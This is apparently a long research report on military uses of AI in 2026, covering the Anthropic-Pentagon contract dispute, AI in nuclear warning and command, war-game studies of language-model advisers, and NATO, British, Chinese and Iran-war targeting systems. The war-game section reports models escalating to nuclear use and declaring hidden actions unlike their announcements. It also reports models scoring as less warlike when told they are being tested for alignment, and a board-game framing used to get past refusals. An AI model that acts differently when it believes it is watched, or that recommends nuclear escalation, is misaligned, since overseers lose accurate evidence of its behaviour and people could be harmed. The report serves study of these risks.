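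OpenAI's terms differ less from Anthropic's than the public quarrel suggested, but the difference matters. Anthropic wanted to forbid any use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, while OpenAI's clause applies only where a government rule already requires human control. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, doesn't ban autonomous weapons. In an internal memo that leaked to The Information, Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". OpenAI said its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety software and with cleared employees involved. That could let it see more of how its models are used than Anthropic could, but outsiders can't check how much more.

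xAI and Google publish less about their terms. Since Hegseth's strategy requires the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, they have presumably accepted some version of it. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems.

The Pentagon originally aimed to stop using Claude by the end of August, but this took longer because Claude was built into too many systems. In September officials expected to have all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to iNews24. The delay gives some support to the Pentagon's worry about depending on one supplier, and it shows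 why a commander can't count on replacing an unreliable model quickly.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, arguing that the September decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree because it had reversed decisions in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December the Washington designation still stood and the Pentagon had moved to other suppliers. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not oblige the Pentagon to use Claude again.

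## Nuclear command and crisis advice: warning systems, pledges and war-game experiments

An analyst who distrusts a language model's summary can check the intercepts if there is time, but officers who receive a warning of nuclear attack have only minutes to check it. No government is known to let AI decide on a nuclear launch, and most nuclear-armed states have promised that people will continue to make that decision. Their promises are much vaguer about software that produces the warning or drafts the options for responding.

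### From rocket exhaust to the president

A missile fired from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. One fired from a submarine near the coast might take 10 to 15. American infrared satellites detect the exhaust soon after launch, but can track the missile only while its engines burn, usually for three to five minutes. Radars in places such as Greenland, Alaska and Britain detect the missile later, when it rises above their horizon. Because the satellites measure heat and the radars measure echoes, something that causes a false reading in one should not cause one in the other.

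Officers at NORAD, the US-Canadian warning command in Colorado, judge whether a warning is real and how confident they are. If they can't rule out an attack, senior commanders join a conference call, including the head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM). The Pentagon's command centre then brings in the president. STRATCOM runs American nuclear forces, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) lists missile threat assessment and nuclear communications among its missions.

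The times below are rough public estimates for a 30-minute flight.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| About 1 | Satellites detect the exhaust |
| 2 to 5 | Warning officers assess the data |
| 5 to 10 | Commanders confer and reach the president |
| 10 to 15 | Radars confirm the attack or see nothing |
| About 20 | Last chance to order land-based missiles out before they are hit |
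| 30 | Warheads arrive |

The 20-minute deadline only matters if the president wants to fire those missiles before losing them. Submarines at sea would survive, so the president could wait. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen. The best argument for using AI in this analysis is that software that shortened it by two minutes would give a president a third more time to decide.

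### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the bomber command showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found none had detected a launch. A simulated attack used for testing had got into the live warning system. NORAD later moved such testing to a separate site.

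On 3 June 1980, screens at the bomber command showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more than 200. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing and differed between command centres, and the sensors again detected no missiles. A faulty computer chip worth 46 cents had put twos into messages that should have reported zero missiles. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

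The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to check because the satellite data themselves were wrong. They showed one American missile, then four more, and the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew that the system was new. He reported a false alarm before the ground radars could have detected a missile, and later said he had been only about 50% sure. Sunlight reflected off high clouds had apparently registered as rocket exhaust.

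In 1979 and 1980, officers could check the warnings on their screens against data from the sensors, but Petrov had to rely on general knowledge about how a war might begin. Machine learning could well help prevent false alarms like the one his satellites produced, since engineers can collect many examples of reflected sunlight. It is less promising for recognising a real nuclear missile attack, because nobody has recorded one and developers would have to train a model largely on tests and simulations. The 1979 data was itself a simulation, so a model trained that way might have classified it as a real attack with high confidence.

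Because real attacks are so rare, most of a warning system's alarms can be false even if it seldom gives a false alarm, just as most detections can be false in a satellite search for rare launchers. For example, if a system gives one false alarm every ten years and the chance of an attack is one in a thousand each year, about 99% of its alarms are false.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", to make sure it could retaliate if an American strike killed its leaders. It entered service in 1985. According to former Soviet officers and Western researchers who interviewed them, leaders would switch it on during a crisis. Sensors would then look for signs of nuclear explosions, such as flashes, ground shocks and radiation, while the system checked whether it could still reach the high command.

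If explosions had occurred and the command was silent, authority would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers considered a version without the crew, but by most accounts the leadership rejected it.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats Perimeter as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggests that automation might attract weaker states that are losing ground. If the accounts of the crew are right, the precedent is only partial, because Perimeter automated the judgement that an attack had happened and the transfer of authority, but left the launch decision to people. Still, a crew cut off from its government, with no evidence but the system's, would have had little basis for refusing.

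Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on Perimeter, thought it made war less likely, because leaders who trusted it would not feel forced to fire on an uncertain warning. That is plausible for a leader facing an alarm like Petrov's. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. Outsiders don't know how it has changed since, or whether it now uses machine learning.

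### What AI does in nuclear command in 2026

Officials talk much more about plans and principles than about particular systems. Air Force and Space Force officials quoted in The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* want AI to speed up decisions and get orders to the right place quickly and securely. It could also help with intelligence, maintenance and logistics. They stress that a machine alone will never decide to use nuclear weapons, but they describe the human as "in or at least on the loop", which would also allow a role limited to supervision.

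General Anthony Cotton, who led STRATCOM until December 2025, was firmer. Warrior Maven's *Pentagon STRATCOM Commander Says Humans Will Control Nuclear Weapons* reports him saying that the command would never have a machine like the one that takes over the arsenal in the film *WarGames*, though he wanted advanced systems to inform people faster. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has said that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly for sensing, analysis, planning and command will have a "possibly existential advantage". GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander* reports that he also wants to preserve human judgement and reduce the risk of miscalculation. Correll was speaking about military AI in general, so his remarks don't show that STRATCOM already uses it to assess missile warnings.

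AI may also enter nuclear command through conventional military networks. JADC2, the Pentagon's strategy for connecting sensors and commanders across the armed services, includes integrating nuclear command. An assessment of enemy movements drafted by software for a conventional campaign could then reach people considering whether to use nuclear weapons.

Researchers generally distinguish these uses by how much harm an error could do. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) identifies benefits in predictive maintenance and operational planning, but also identifies some risks as inherent in machine learning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* also lists automation bias and fabricated output as hazards.

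Other nuclear powers have disclosed even less. Britain promised in 2022 to keep political control of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". That wording allows for such use but does not confirm it.

### What the pledges cover

Of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea have made some statement about human control over nuclear weapons use. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects these statements.

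| Statement | What people are to control | Warning and advice |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | Actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Partly covered |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not covered |
| US law, December 2024 | Carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use | Advice not mentioned |
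| China, November 2025 | All relevant weapon systems | Not mentioned |
| India, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons | Not mentioned |
| United States, May 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop nuclear use | Partly covered |
| Russia, 2026 | A "decisive role" for human judgement in the nuclear field | Unclear |

Pakistan has said that it supports human control over nuclear decisions and has urged other nuclear states to endorse it.

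The American, British and French statement is the broadest of the clear statements, because "informing" a decision presumably includes warning and analysis. But it requires human involvement without excluding AI. A warning officer who reads a machine's assessment and passes it on is involved, even if the officer cannot check it. The Pentagon's definition of "in the loop" concerns a person who selects and authorises targets, so it is unclear what the phrase requires of someone reading a warning. The Arms Control Association notes that states have not agreed on definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations and are not discussing how to enforce the principle.

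Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The pledge is valuable as a shared US-Chinese position, but a president who relied entirely on a machine's false warning when deciding to use nuclear weapons would still comply with it.

The American law, Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, is weaker than the version the House of Representatives first passed. That version banned federal funding for launching nuclear weapons with autonomous systems that lacked meaningful human control, according to FCNL's *Why Humans Not AI Should Control Nuclear Weapons* (2024). The final text, reproduced by CustomsMobile, states a US policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including those that keep the weapons working, confirm that orders are genuine, and require "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's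 decision. AGORA, Georgetown University's database of AI laws, lists the section under the title "Sense of Congress".

*U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by the advocacy group Encode, says the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications. Encode helped develop the section, so leaving these uses open seems to be deliberate. A later Senate bill, summarised in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but even that ban would not cover advice from AI.

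Russia accepts human control as "an important constraint" on military AI in general. But in December 2024 it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law doesn't define them. The objection has some merit, but it also leaves Russia free to decide what its own promise of human control means.

### Early war games with language models

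These pledges mostly don't cover advice, so it matters what advice language models give. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which eight copies of one model each ran an invented country for 14 simulated days. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran five models ten times in each of three scenarios, for a total of 150 games. They scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

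All five models escalated at first, and none showed a significant fall in escalation over the two weeks. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in roughly 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions. GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training, used them in about 7% of its actions. Before one strike it wrote, "We have it! Let's use it." That model would not be a sensible choice as an adviser, and all five are now long out of date.

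Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with one small model from the French company Mistral. Making its output less random cut the average escalation score by up to 48%. Asking it to write down de-escalation strategies before acting cut the score by 57% and ended nuclear use. They conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. Their result shows that a model's tendency to escalate can be changed, but if fewer than 50 words of instruction can reduce it this much, a different instruction could probably increase it.

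### Models compared with people

Escalation scores for AI models are hard to interpret without a human baseline. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and three OpenAI models handled the same simulated crisis near Taiwan. The game had no nuclear option. Players first set rules for using a new AI weapon against Chinese militia boats, then responded after the weapon had misfired and caused casualties.

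GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference from the experts on 16 of the 21 possible actions, GPT-4 on ten and GPT-4o on nine. The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also used the AI weapon more often to choose targets. Lamparth and colleagues conclude only that models "can be more aggressive".

Each model had to simulate a discussion among six advisers, who mostly made short statements and agreed with one another. Describing all six advisers as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the choices. A president who wanted opposing views would have got very little from these models, although newer ones may do better.

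*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with groups of students in four crisis exercises. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round. The models mostly justified their choices in terms of stability and cooperation, so peaceful language is a poor guide to the severity of the action they recommend.

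### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, simulated 21 nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. In every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The games lasted 329 turns in total.

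At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit, but the games with time limits also had different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

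All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the war games, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action, and a rule simulating accidents escalated it to all-out war.

Other rules also encouraged escalation. The side that escalated more gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so a player that made a concession usually lost ground. Deaths didn't affect who won. Payne also gave the models leaders to play, one of them "unpredictable" with a high tolerance for risk. Each model played both leaders and kept some of its own style, so the roles don't fully explain the models' behavior. But Gemini's boasts about its reputation for unpredictability came partly from the role it was given.

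### One model, three very different results

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less nuclear use. They put 151 scenarios to eight models, varying the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of answers but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested a single decision in a game and got almost the opposite result. The model advised a country whose enemy could not retaliate. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory, the instructions demanded a win, and the prompt did not mention civilians. All three experiments included GPT-5.2.

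| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 had to do | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Win a contest lasting many turns | 64% of its games |
| Touchent | Make the last move when a launch ensures victory | 100% of answers in English |

Part of the gap arises because Payne's games contained about 31 choices each, so even a 2% chance of nuclear use per choice would produce it in nearly half of the games. Differences between the tasks probably explain most of the rest. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. We therefore can't use these experiments to estimate how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike to a real government.

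### What the experiments do show about advice

The same model can change its recommendation even when the crisis has not changed. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would get a fluent answer with no sign that another run might produce a different one.

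Asking a model the same question several times would take little extra time, even during an alert, and would expose the least stable answers, but a stable answer could still be wrong. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

Language can also affect whether a model launches. When the launch was unnecessary for victory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of Touchent's English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Most of the other companies' models launched nearly every time in both languages. In Jensen and colleagues' test, models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The gap may reflect real differences in how the two countries would act, but an American officer who used a model to predict North Korea's next move could overestimate the danger.

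Safety tests may not show how a model will behave once deployed. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average from about 21 to 7, and all 20 models' scores fell. The sentence mentions human values as well as a test, so the models may have taken it as an instruction to be more humane. Under either explanation, a low score in an obvious test is weak evidence of how a model would respond to an ordinary request from a military planner.

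None of these experiments gave a model's advice to a real decision-maker and measured whether it changed the decision. People might ignore a reckless suggestion, or accept it because they had no time to consider alternatives. Jensen and colleagues also have no human answers to their scenarios for comparison, so it is unknown whether experts would threaten nuclear force less often than the models did.

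The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* argues that the Pentagon should use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate. This makes sense for planners with weeks to spare, who could run thousands of games, look for moves that nobody had considered and ask experts which ones are plausible. But the frequency of a move in these games is weak evidence of how likely a real government is to make it.

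## NATO, Britain and China: adoption from 2024 to 2026

Researchers could read every word the models wrote in the nuclear war games, but armed forces disclose much less about their software, and how much they disclose varies by country. NATO announces its purchases, British ministers answer questions in Parliament, and much of what outsiders know about China comes from its army's requests for bids. A request for bids is good evidence that the army wants a product, but not that a company built it, that it worked or that any officer has used it.

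| System | Best public evidence | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| NATO's Maven Smart System | Official statements | In use at headquarters and in exercises |
| Poland's Saturn | Press reports of a contract | Purchase |
| France's Arcadia | Press report | Tested in an exercise |
| Britain's Asgard | Official statements | Prototype used in an exercise |
| Britain's digital targeting web | Official statements | Still in development in July 2026 |
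| China's command software | Procurement records | Requests, some contracts and a few reported trials |

### NATO's version of Maven

NATO's communications agency, NCIA, bought its own version of the Maven Smart System from Palantir on 25 March 2025. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) reports that the purchase took six months from when the requirement was outlined, making it one of the fastest in the alliance's history. The system went to Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations from its headquarters in Belgium, SHAPE.

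Staff first used the software in an exercise that May. A subordinate headquarters at Brunssum in the Netherlands then led the introduction of the software below SHAPE, according to the Joint Warfare Centre (2025), NATO's training centre in Norway. A year after the purchase, both SHAPE and Brunssum were running it, but Vice Admiral Morley told Janes, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us."

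The system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 (Joint Warfare Centre, *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*, 2026). NATO's security board separately cleared it for the alliance's classified network, so staff may now use it in real missions as well as exercises. Some reports, including Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (2026), omit the word "technical". The word matters because NCIA certified that the software met the command's requirements, not that officers made better decisions with it. NATO still had to extend the system to the rest of the command's headquarters.

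The system has more than 10,000 users, according to SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, but that figure doesn't separate people who build targets from people who read reports. In the main 2026 exercise, the training centre used the software to automate the script and the opposing side's responses, which doesn't test whether the software finds the right targets.

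The evidence for use against a real adversary is weaker. According to the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії* (2026), The Times reported in July 2026 that NATO had deployed the system to track Russian troops. This is plausible, since NATO bought the system for such work, but it is a second-hand press report.

Some NATO members are buying Maven for themselves. Poland signed a contract in late November 2026 for a version it will call Saturn (Jones, 2026, *Poland strikes deal with US tech firm for military AI tool*). The contract is worth $300 million over five years, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Ministry of Defense happy with purchase of AI from Palantir* (2026).

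Other NATO members are wary of depending on Palantir, the American company behind Maven. France tested its own AI command system, Arcadia, in a 2026 NATO exercise, and a French general asked whether the country should "adopt Maven blindly", according to AFCEA, a military communications association. The Dutch House of Representatives has called for an alternative to Palantir within two years.

### Who answers for a target built from several countries' data?

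If the missile launcher's depot became a NATO target, one member might supply a satellite image, another an intercepted phone call, and a third the aircraft.

Each country can attach conditions to the data it shares, and the software enforces them, which is more reliable than trusting staff not to forward an email. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the AI chief of NATO's Maven team, told SIGNAL Media that if a country marks an image "not for targeting", a tag can keep it out of the targeting part of the system.

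But a tag like that could also hide a reason not to strike. If the restricted image shows that part of the depot is now a clinic, the people reviewing the target might never see it. A safer rule would let them use such an image to stop a strike, even if nobody may use it to justify one.

The tags control who may use the data but don't settle who is responsible for the result. Under general international law, each country is responsible for what its own forces do, so the country that sent the aircraft can't excuse a strike by blaming an ally's image. A country that knowingly helps with an unlawful attack can share responsibility. But the country that supplied an outdated image may not have known how NATO would use it, and the country that dropped the bomb may not have known how old the image was.

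In past NATO operations, members could refuse to let their own aircraft attack a particular target. That is a useful check, but the officer who decides still depends on the shared file.

Like Maven's American supporters, Lubecke regards the system as a step forward for accountability. But Lubecke also wants machines to pass data directly to one another, so that "the human can only get involved when they have to". Investigators will find fewer people in the records as more data passes this way.

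### Britain's targeting web and Asgard

Britain is trying to connect the sensors and weapons of its army, navy and air force in what it calls a digital targeting web. In an example of how it might work from POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, a ground radar picks up a suspected tank and the system alerts a commander that a drone is close enough to check. Once the drone confirms the tank, the software matches it with the best weapon nearby. The Ministry of Defence describes the web as decision support for people.

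The British government announced £1 billion for the Digital Targeting Web in 2025. It accepted a defence review's recommendation to deliver a minimal version in 2026 and the web itself in 2027. But in January 2026 Luke Pollard, a defence minister, told Parliament that full implementation would have no target date because the web would need "constant evolution". His answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Military Intelligence* (2026), describes the first version as the digitisation of "selected targeting processes". On 17 July the Ministry of Defence still referred to a commitment to develop the web (UK Parliament, *Military Intelligence*, 2026).

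It will be hard to tell whether the government has kept its promise. RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain’s Digital Targeting Web* (2025) points out that the web is neither a project nor a programme and has no end state. Officials told companies only that they wanted to increase the "scale, pace and precision" of targeting by 2030, so almost any improvement would count. The think tank also doubted that the command in charge had enough authority over the three services, and warned that dedicated money would not arrive until 2027. It suggested using a NATO exercise that year as the test.

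Asgard, the British Army's contribution, is further along. The digital system is meant to help soldiers find and attack targets at much greater distances, and the Army took a prototype to a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. The exercise shows that a working version exists, but not how it would perform against an enemy who jams its radio links and hides among civilians.

The ministry expects the web to speed up decisions, but a claim about speed means little unless we know which steps were timed. Suppose soldiers need 5 minutes to notice a vehicle, 15 to confirm what it is, and 20 to choose a weapon and send the order. Software that cuts the last stage to 2 minutes makes that stage ten times faster, but the whole process only falls from 40 minutes to 22. An army could truthfully report either figure. It could also report a larger speedup by cutting the 15 minutes of confirmation, the step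 that protects civilians.

Exercises are a good way to measure mistakes as well as speed, because the organisers know what every vehicle is. The Army could publish the share of wrong identifications alongside any figure for time saved.

### China's "intelligentized" warfare

Chinese leaders describe the modernisation of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) as having three stages. Mechanisation brought modern machinery such as tanks and aircraft, and informatisation links forces through networks and data. "Intelligentisation" adds AI to analyse the data, speed up decisions and make strikes more precise. The PLA is now working on the second and third stages at the same time.

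According to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), PLA doctrine treats an enemy force as a system that depends on its connections. The PLA would try to paralyse the force by hitting its sensors, communications and headquarters, rather than destroy every ship and aircraft. Against an American carrier group, for example, it might first attack the radar aircraft and satellite links that supply the ships with target locations. The PLA wants AI to combine data from many sources and find these weak points.

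To see what the PLA has tried to buy, Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 of its public requests for AI-related bids from 2023 and 2024, and read a large share of them closely. One request was for software that automatically matches intelligence from several sources by the target's location. Another was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft or drones at once across more than 200 miles. Others were for tools to predict political tension and unrest from news, social media and business data.

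Most of the targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few were for assessing damage. Many focused on ships and submarines, which fits a force preparing for a possible war over Taiwan. Such software could also use images from China's growing fleet of satellites.

Most of the requests in these records had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes. None was for a major weapon system. The records also omit secret projects, so they could understate what the PLA has as easily as overstate it. Outsiders can't check the quotations, because the requests are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues withheld the references as too sensitive.

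Reuters faced a similar limit in 2025. After reviewing hundreds of Chinese papers, patents and procurement records, it could not establish whether companies had built all the products (Taipei Times, 2025). ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) analyses three years of PLA notices and argues that American chips would help the PLA develop military AI. But ETO belongs to the same Georgetown centre as Probasco and colleagues, and its paper relies partly on the centre's earlier work, so it isn't independent confirmation.

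### DeepSeek and the PLA's own doubts

Anyone can download the language models made by DeepSeek, a Chinese company, so the PLA can run them on its own computers. The company has no practical way to see or limit what officers do with them. The Pentagon spent much of 2026 in court over a supplier's limits on how it could use AI, a problem the PLA is unlikely to face with DeepSeek.

*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) identifies dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period that asked for tools based on DeepSeek. Reuters counted about a dozen such tenders in 2025, according to Taiwan News (2025). The two searches probably used different methods, and both counts are tiny for a platform that publishes around 25,000 notices a day. Still, some of these notices led to contracts, mostly with private companies, and a contract is better evidence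 of adoption than a request.

Evidence of actual use is harder to find. Cheung and Lau mention trials, and a senior engineer at a state aircraft design institute said his team was using DeepSeek for aeronautical research, which is design work rather than command.

Chinese military researchers disagree about how far to trust these models. Some at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology praise DeepSeek for needing less computing power, which would let it run on Chinese chips and keep working when jamming cuts a unit off. Others have found that one version of the model sometimes gives unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. They also report that results are hard to reproduce on a poor network and that some tests were too small to support firm conclusions.

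PLA authors also worry that "black-box" reasoning could weaken human oversight and make it harder to decide who is accountable for a death. Supporters of wider use propose safeguards such as watermarks and stricter log-ins. These could help show who used a model and where an output came from, but not whether the model's advice was sound.

The PLA answers to the Communist Party, and political officers serve alongside its commanders, so trust in AI is also a political matter. Supporters present DeepSeek as a political achievement because it reduces China's dependence on foreign technology. Institutions that favour DeepSeek still want oversight that preserves human authority.

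Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants decision software partly because it distrusts its own officers' judgement. Those same officers would still have to catch the software's mistakes. The software might also appeal to the Party because it could let senior leaders direct distant units more closely. But leaders who don't trust a captain to decide alone also have reason to distrust a model that nobody can explain. The last two points are inferences about what the Party wants, not findings from PLA documents.

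### Do rivals force each other to speed up?

*Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* (Hart, 2025) argues that NATO has no choice but to automate. In 2011 the alliance struggled to hit 20 to 30 targets a day in Libya, a fairly weak state. In a war against an equal, it would have to hit hundreds a day and respond to some targets, such as enemy artillery, faster than people can decide. Hart, a retired British air vice-marshal, wants software to raise NATO's capacity more than tenfold without extra staff, and wants commanders, lawyers and politicians to become comfortable with "limited, and sometimes no, direct human involvement". He now advises Oracle, which sells the kind of cloud computing he recommends.

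Most of this argument doesn't depend on what AI a rival has. An enemy with thousands of guns and launchers would present thousands of targets even if it used no AI. If a team now spends ten hours of work on each target, the tenfold goal would leave it one hour for each. That is safe only if software can do the other nine hours' work as well as people did, and armed forces have published very little evidence that it can.

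Another worry is that a rival with faster software would strike first. NATO planners can't dismiss this just because public evidence is weak, since China would hide its best systems. Probasco and colleagues urge American military leaders to stay ahead, although they have no information on how well the Chinese systems work. They also recommend several measures that don't require faster strikes, such as making American forces harder to find, deceiving Chinese sensors, and talking to Beijing about how each side uses decision software. They warn that relying too much on such software could cause miscalculation and escalation.

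These precautions make sense whether the PLA's software is good or bad. Cutting the time people have to check a target is much harder to justify, because the benefit depends on how fast the rival really is, while the extra mistakes would happen either way.

Chinese planners could make the same error about the West. If they judged Britain by its announcements, they would see a billion-pound network linking every sensor to every weapon, promised for 2027. They might then speed up their own programme to match a system that British ministers still described as a future capability.

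## The Iran war of 2026: AI-supported targeting at full scale

US forces have used their targeting software in a major war, while Britain has tried its own in exercises and outsiders know about most of China's only from requests for bids. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, in what the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. Within 24 hours, American forces had struck more than 1,000 targets with help from the Maven Smart System. CSIS says this is ten times what was possible before the software, but doesn't explain the comparison. The number of targets a force can hit in a day also depends on how many aircraft, missiles and bombs it has within range.

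CENTCOM put the total at about 6,000 after 13 days (*Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days*, 2026), just over 11,000 after 29 days (*Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days*, 2026) and more than 13,000 by 6 April, the 38th day (*Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet*, 2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) dates the 13,000 total to the one-month mark, but CENTCOM's 29-day figure is lower. The averages below are the increases between these rounded totals divided by the number of days between them.

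| Up to | Targets struck | Average per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February (day 1) | More than 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| 12 March (day 13) | About 6,000 | About 420 |
| 28 March (day 29) | More than 11,000 | About 310 |
| 6 April (day 38) | More than 13,000 | About 220 |

The first day was about three times as busy as the average day, and the pace kept falling afterwards. That fits a campaign that began with a long target list prepared in advance. The decline could also reflect tired crews, dwindling munitions or a shortage of worthwhile targets.

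Target counts and strike counts also measure different things. By 11 March the United States had hit 5,500 targets, while Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. Israel therefore hit fewer targets than the United States, even though its strike count is higher than the American target count.

### Planned targets and targets found in flight

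General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic, according to a Pentagon news story on the website of Joint Base San Antonio. That leaves about 9,000, or 69%, that planners had chosen beforehand.

American officials had been developing plans and targets for a war with Iran for decades. The Israeli military said that the United States and Israel spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the attack, and two people familiar with the planning told The Washington Post that many of the sites came from Israeli intelligence. Planners added hundreds more in the last few weeks before the attack. A newspaper report that AI chose 1,000 targets on the first day therefore probably credits the software with a lot of work that people had done earlier.

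During the planning, Maven suggested targets, supplied precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance, according to The Washington Post. "Suggested" could mean that Maven found a site nobody had on file, or that it moved an existing record to the top of a list. No public account establishes how often each happened.

The ranking of targets can still decide which ones get bombed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, reportedly told the White House in July that US forces never struck about 20% of the targets they had designated for the campaign. If the 9,000 planned targets are the other 80%, about 2,250 sites were never struck. A building near the bottom of the ranking had a fair chance of surviving the war, so an error in the ranking could matter as much as an error in the target list.

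Maven also matched targets with units and weapons, as it had in the Pentagon's demonstrations. After a strike, it could go through the damage reports and produce a new list in minutes, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

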